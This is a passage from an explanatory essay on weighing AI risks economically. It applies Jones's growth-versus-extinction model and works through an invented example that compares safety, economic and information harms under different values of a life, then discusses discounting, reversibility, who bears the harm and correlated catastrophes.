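At first, people should use AI because the 10% benefit is greater than the 1% risk of death multiplied by 6, the value of life relative to extra consumption. That value rises as people grow richer, and they should stop using AI when it reaches 10, because the expected loss then equals the benefit.

How long people should continue depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to their wellbeing, they should continue for 40 years, by which time they would consume about 55 times as much and have accepted a 33% chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster, as many economists assume, they should stop after four or five years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start.

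Medical progress could justify accepting a larger risk from AI. If AI helps people live longer as well as consume more, the extra years of life don't lose value as people get richer in the way that extra consumption does.

Jones doesn't model rivalry, but his rule can be applied to the growth and risk that rivalry adds. At the starting value of life, an extra percentage point of extinction risk is worth accepting only if it brings more than six extra points of growth. If rivalry added 0.1 points of risk, it would therefore have to add more than 0.6 points of growth, and if it added only 0.5, it would do more harm than good. Nobody has measured how much rivalry adds to either. The rule also assumes a decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and losses, whereas rival governments mostly count their own.

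### An example with three sets of weights

The numbers in this example are invented. Over five years, rivalry changes the chance of three harms:

- Safety: the chance of an AI-assisted attack that would kill 50,000 people rises from 1% to 2%. That adds 500 expected deaths.
- Economy: the chance of a trade split that would cost $40 billion rises from 20% to 35%, which adds $6 billion of expected losses. Rivalry also makes AI cheaper, which saves $2 billion, so the net loss is $4 billion.
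- Information: the chance of a propaganda campaign that would mislead 50 million people rises from 10% to 14%. That adds an expected 2 million misled people.

The table converts these losses into billions of dollars. The first set of weights uses the severity scale's value for a life at the catastrophe threshold, and the others use the official American value.

| Value of a death, and of misleading one person | Safety | Economy | Information | Largest loss |
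|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 and $100 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.2 | Economy |
| $13.2 million and $100 | 6.6 | 4 | 0.2 | Safety |
| $13.2 million and $5,000 | 6.6 | 4 | 10 | Information |

Each kind of harm ranks first under one set of weights, although the estimates of harm are the same in all of them. The safety harm outweighs the economic harm when a death is valued at more than $8 million ($4 billion ÷ 500). The American value for a death is above that threshold and the British value is below it, so officials in the two countries could agree on every fact and still rank these harms differently. If a death is valued at $13.2 million, the informational harm outweighs the safety harm once misleading one person is valued at more than $3,300.

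The ranking of harms depends as much on the estimates as on the weights. If rivalry raised the chance of the attack by half a percentage point instead of a whole one, a death would have to be valued at $16 million for the loss of safety to rank first. The existing evidence isn't precise enough to distinguish between these two estimates, so any published ranking should include the value at which it reverses.

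### Harms that last

A five-year total doesn't distinguish a harm that ends in the sixth year from one that never ends. Economists instead add up all future losses, giving later ones less weight. At a discount rate of 3% a year, losing $1 billion a year for three years is equivalent to losing about $2.8 billion now. Losing it every year forever is equivalent to losing $33 billion now, or $100 billion at a discount rate of 1%.

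If two mistakes seem equally harmful today, the reversible one is less serious, because a government can stop the damage when it learns more. The US government could end its restriction on Anthropic's models after 18 days, but a developer that publishes a model's parameters can't take them back once people have downloaded them. This difference generally favours giving extra weight to safety. But some economic and informational harms are also hard to undo, such as a permanent loss of customers to foreign suppliers or the collapse of a political system that propaganda helped to destroy.

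### Who bears the harm

A total can also obscure who bears the harm. Saeri and colleagues' panel rated AI users and members of the public as the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, but gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for addressing them. It rated companies that provide computing power and data among the least vulnerable. Those who decide how fast to develop AI may therefore bear little of the resulting harm.

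A government that counts only its own citizens can rank harms differently from one that counts everyone. Suppose that in the invented example, 100 of the 500 expected deaths and half of the $4 billion loss occur in one country. At $13.2 million a death, its government would value the deaths at $1.3 billion and the economic loss at $2 billion. It would rank the economic loss as the greater harm, although the deaths are the greater harm for the world as a whole.

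Losing the same amount of money also hurts poor people more than rich people. In Cerutti and colleagues' estimate, poorer countries lose 1% of their GDP. That is about 0.2% of world output, but those countries have roughly two-thirds of the world's people. If a 1% loss of income counts equally for everyone, the average loss per person is about 0.7%, more than three times the loss as a share of world output.

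### Harms that occur together

Eighteen of the 24 risks in the Delphi study had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe also depends on how correlated the risks are. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance, the combined chance would be 85% if they were independent and 10% if they all came from the same event. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined chance, but they think the outcomes are probably correlated.

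Expected losses can be added if each harm is equally bad whether or not the other happens. But harms often make each other worse. Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals and a disinformation campaign each have a 10% chance of happening and would each cause 100 units of harm. If they happen together, they cause another 200 units, because patients don't know which hospitals are open. If the two events were independent, they would happen together 1% of the time, and the expected harm would be 22 units. If a single international crisis caused both, they would always happen together, and the expected harm would be 40 units.

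Rivalry could create such a link, since a government in a crisis might use both kinds of attack at once. Estimating each harm separately would then understate the loss attributable to rivalry, even if each estimate were correct.
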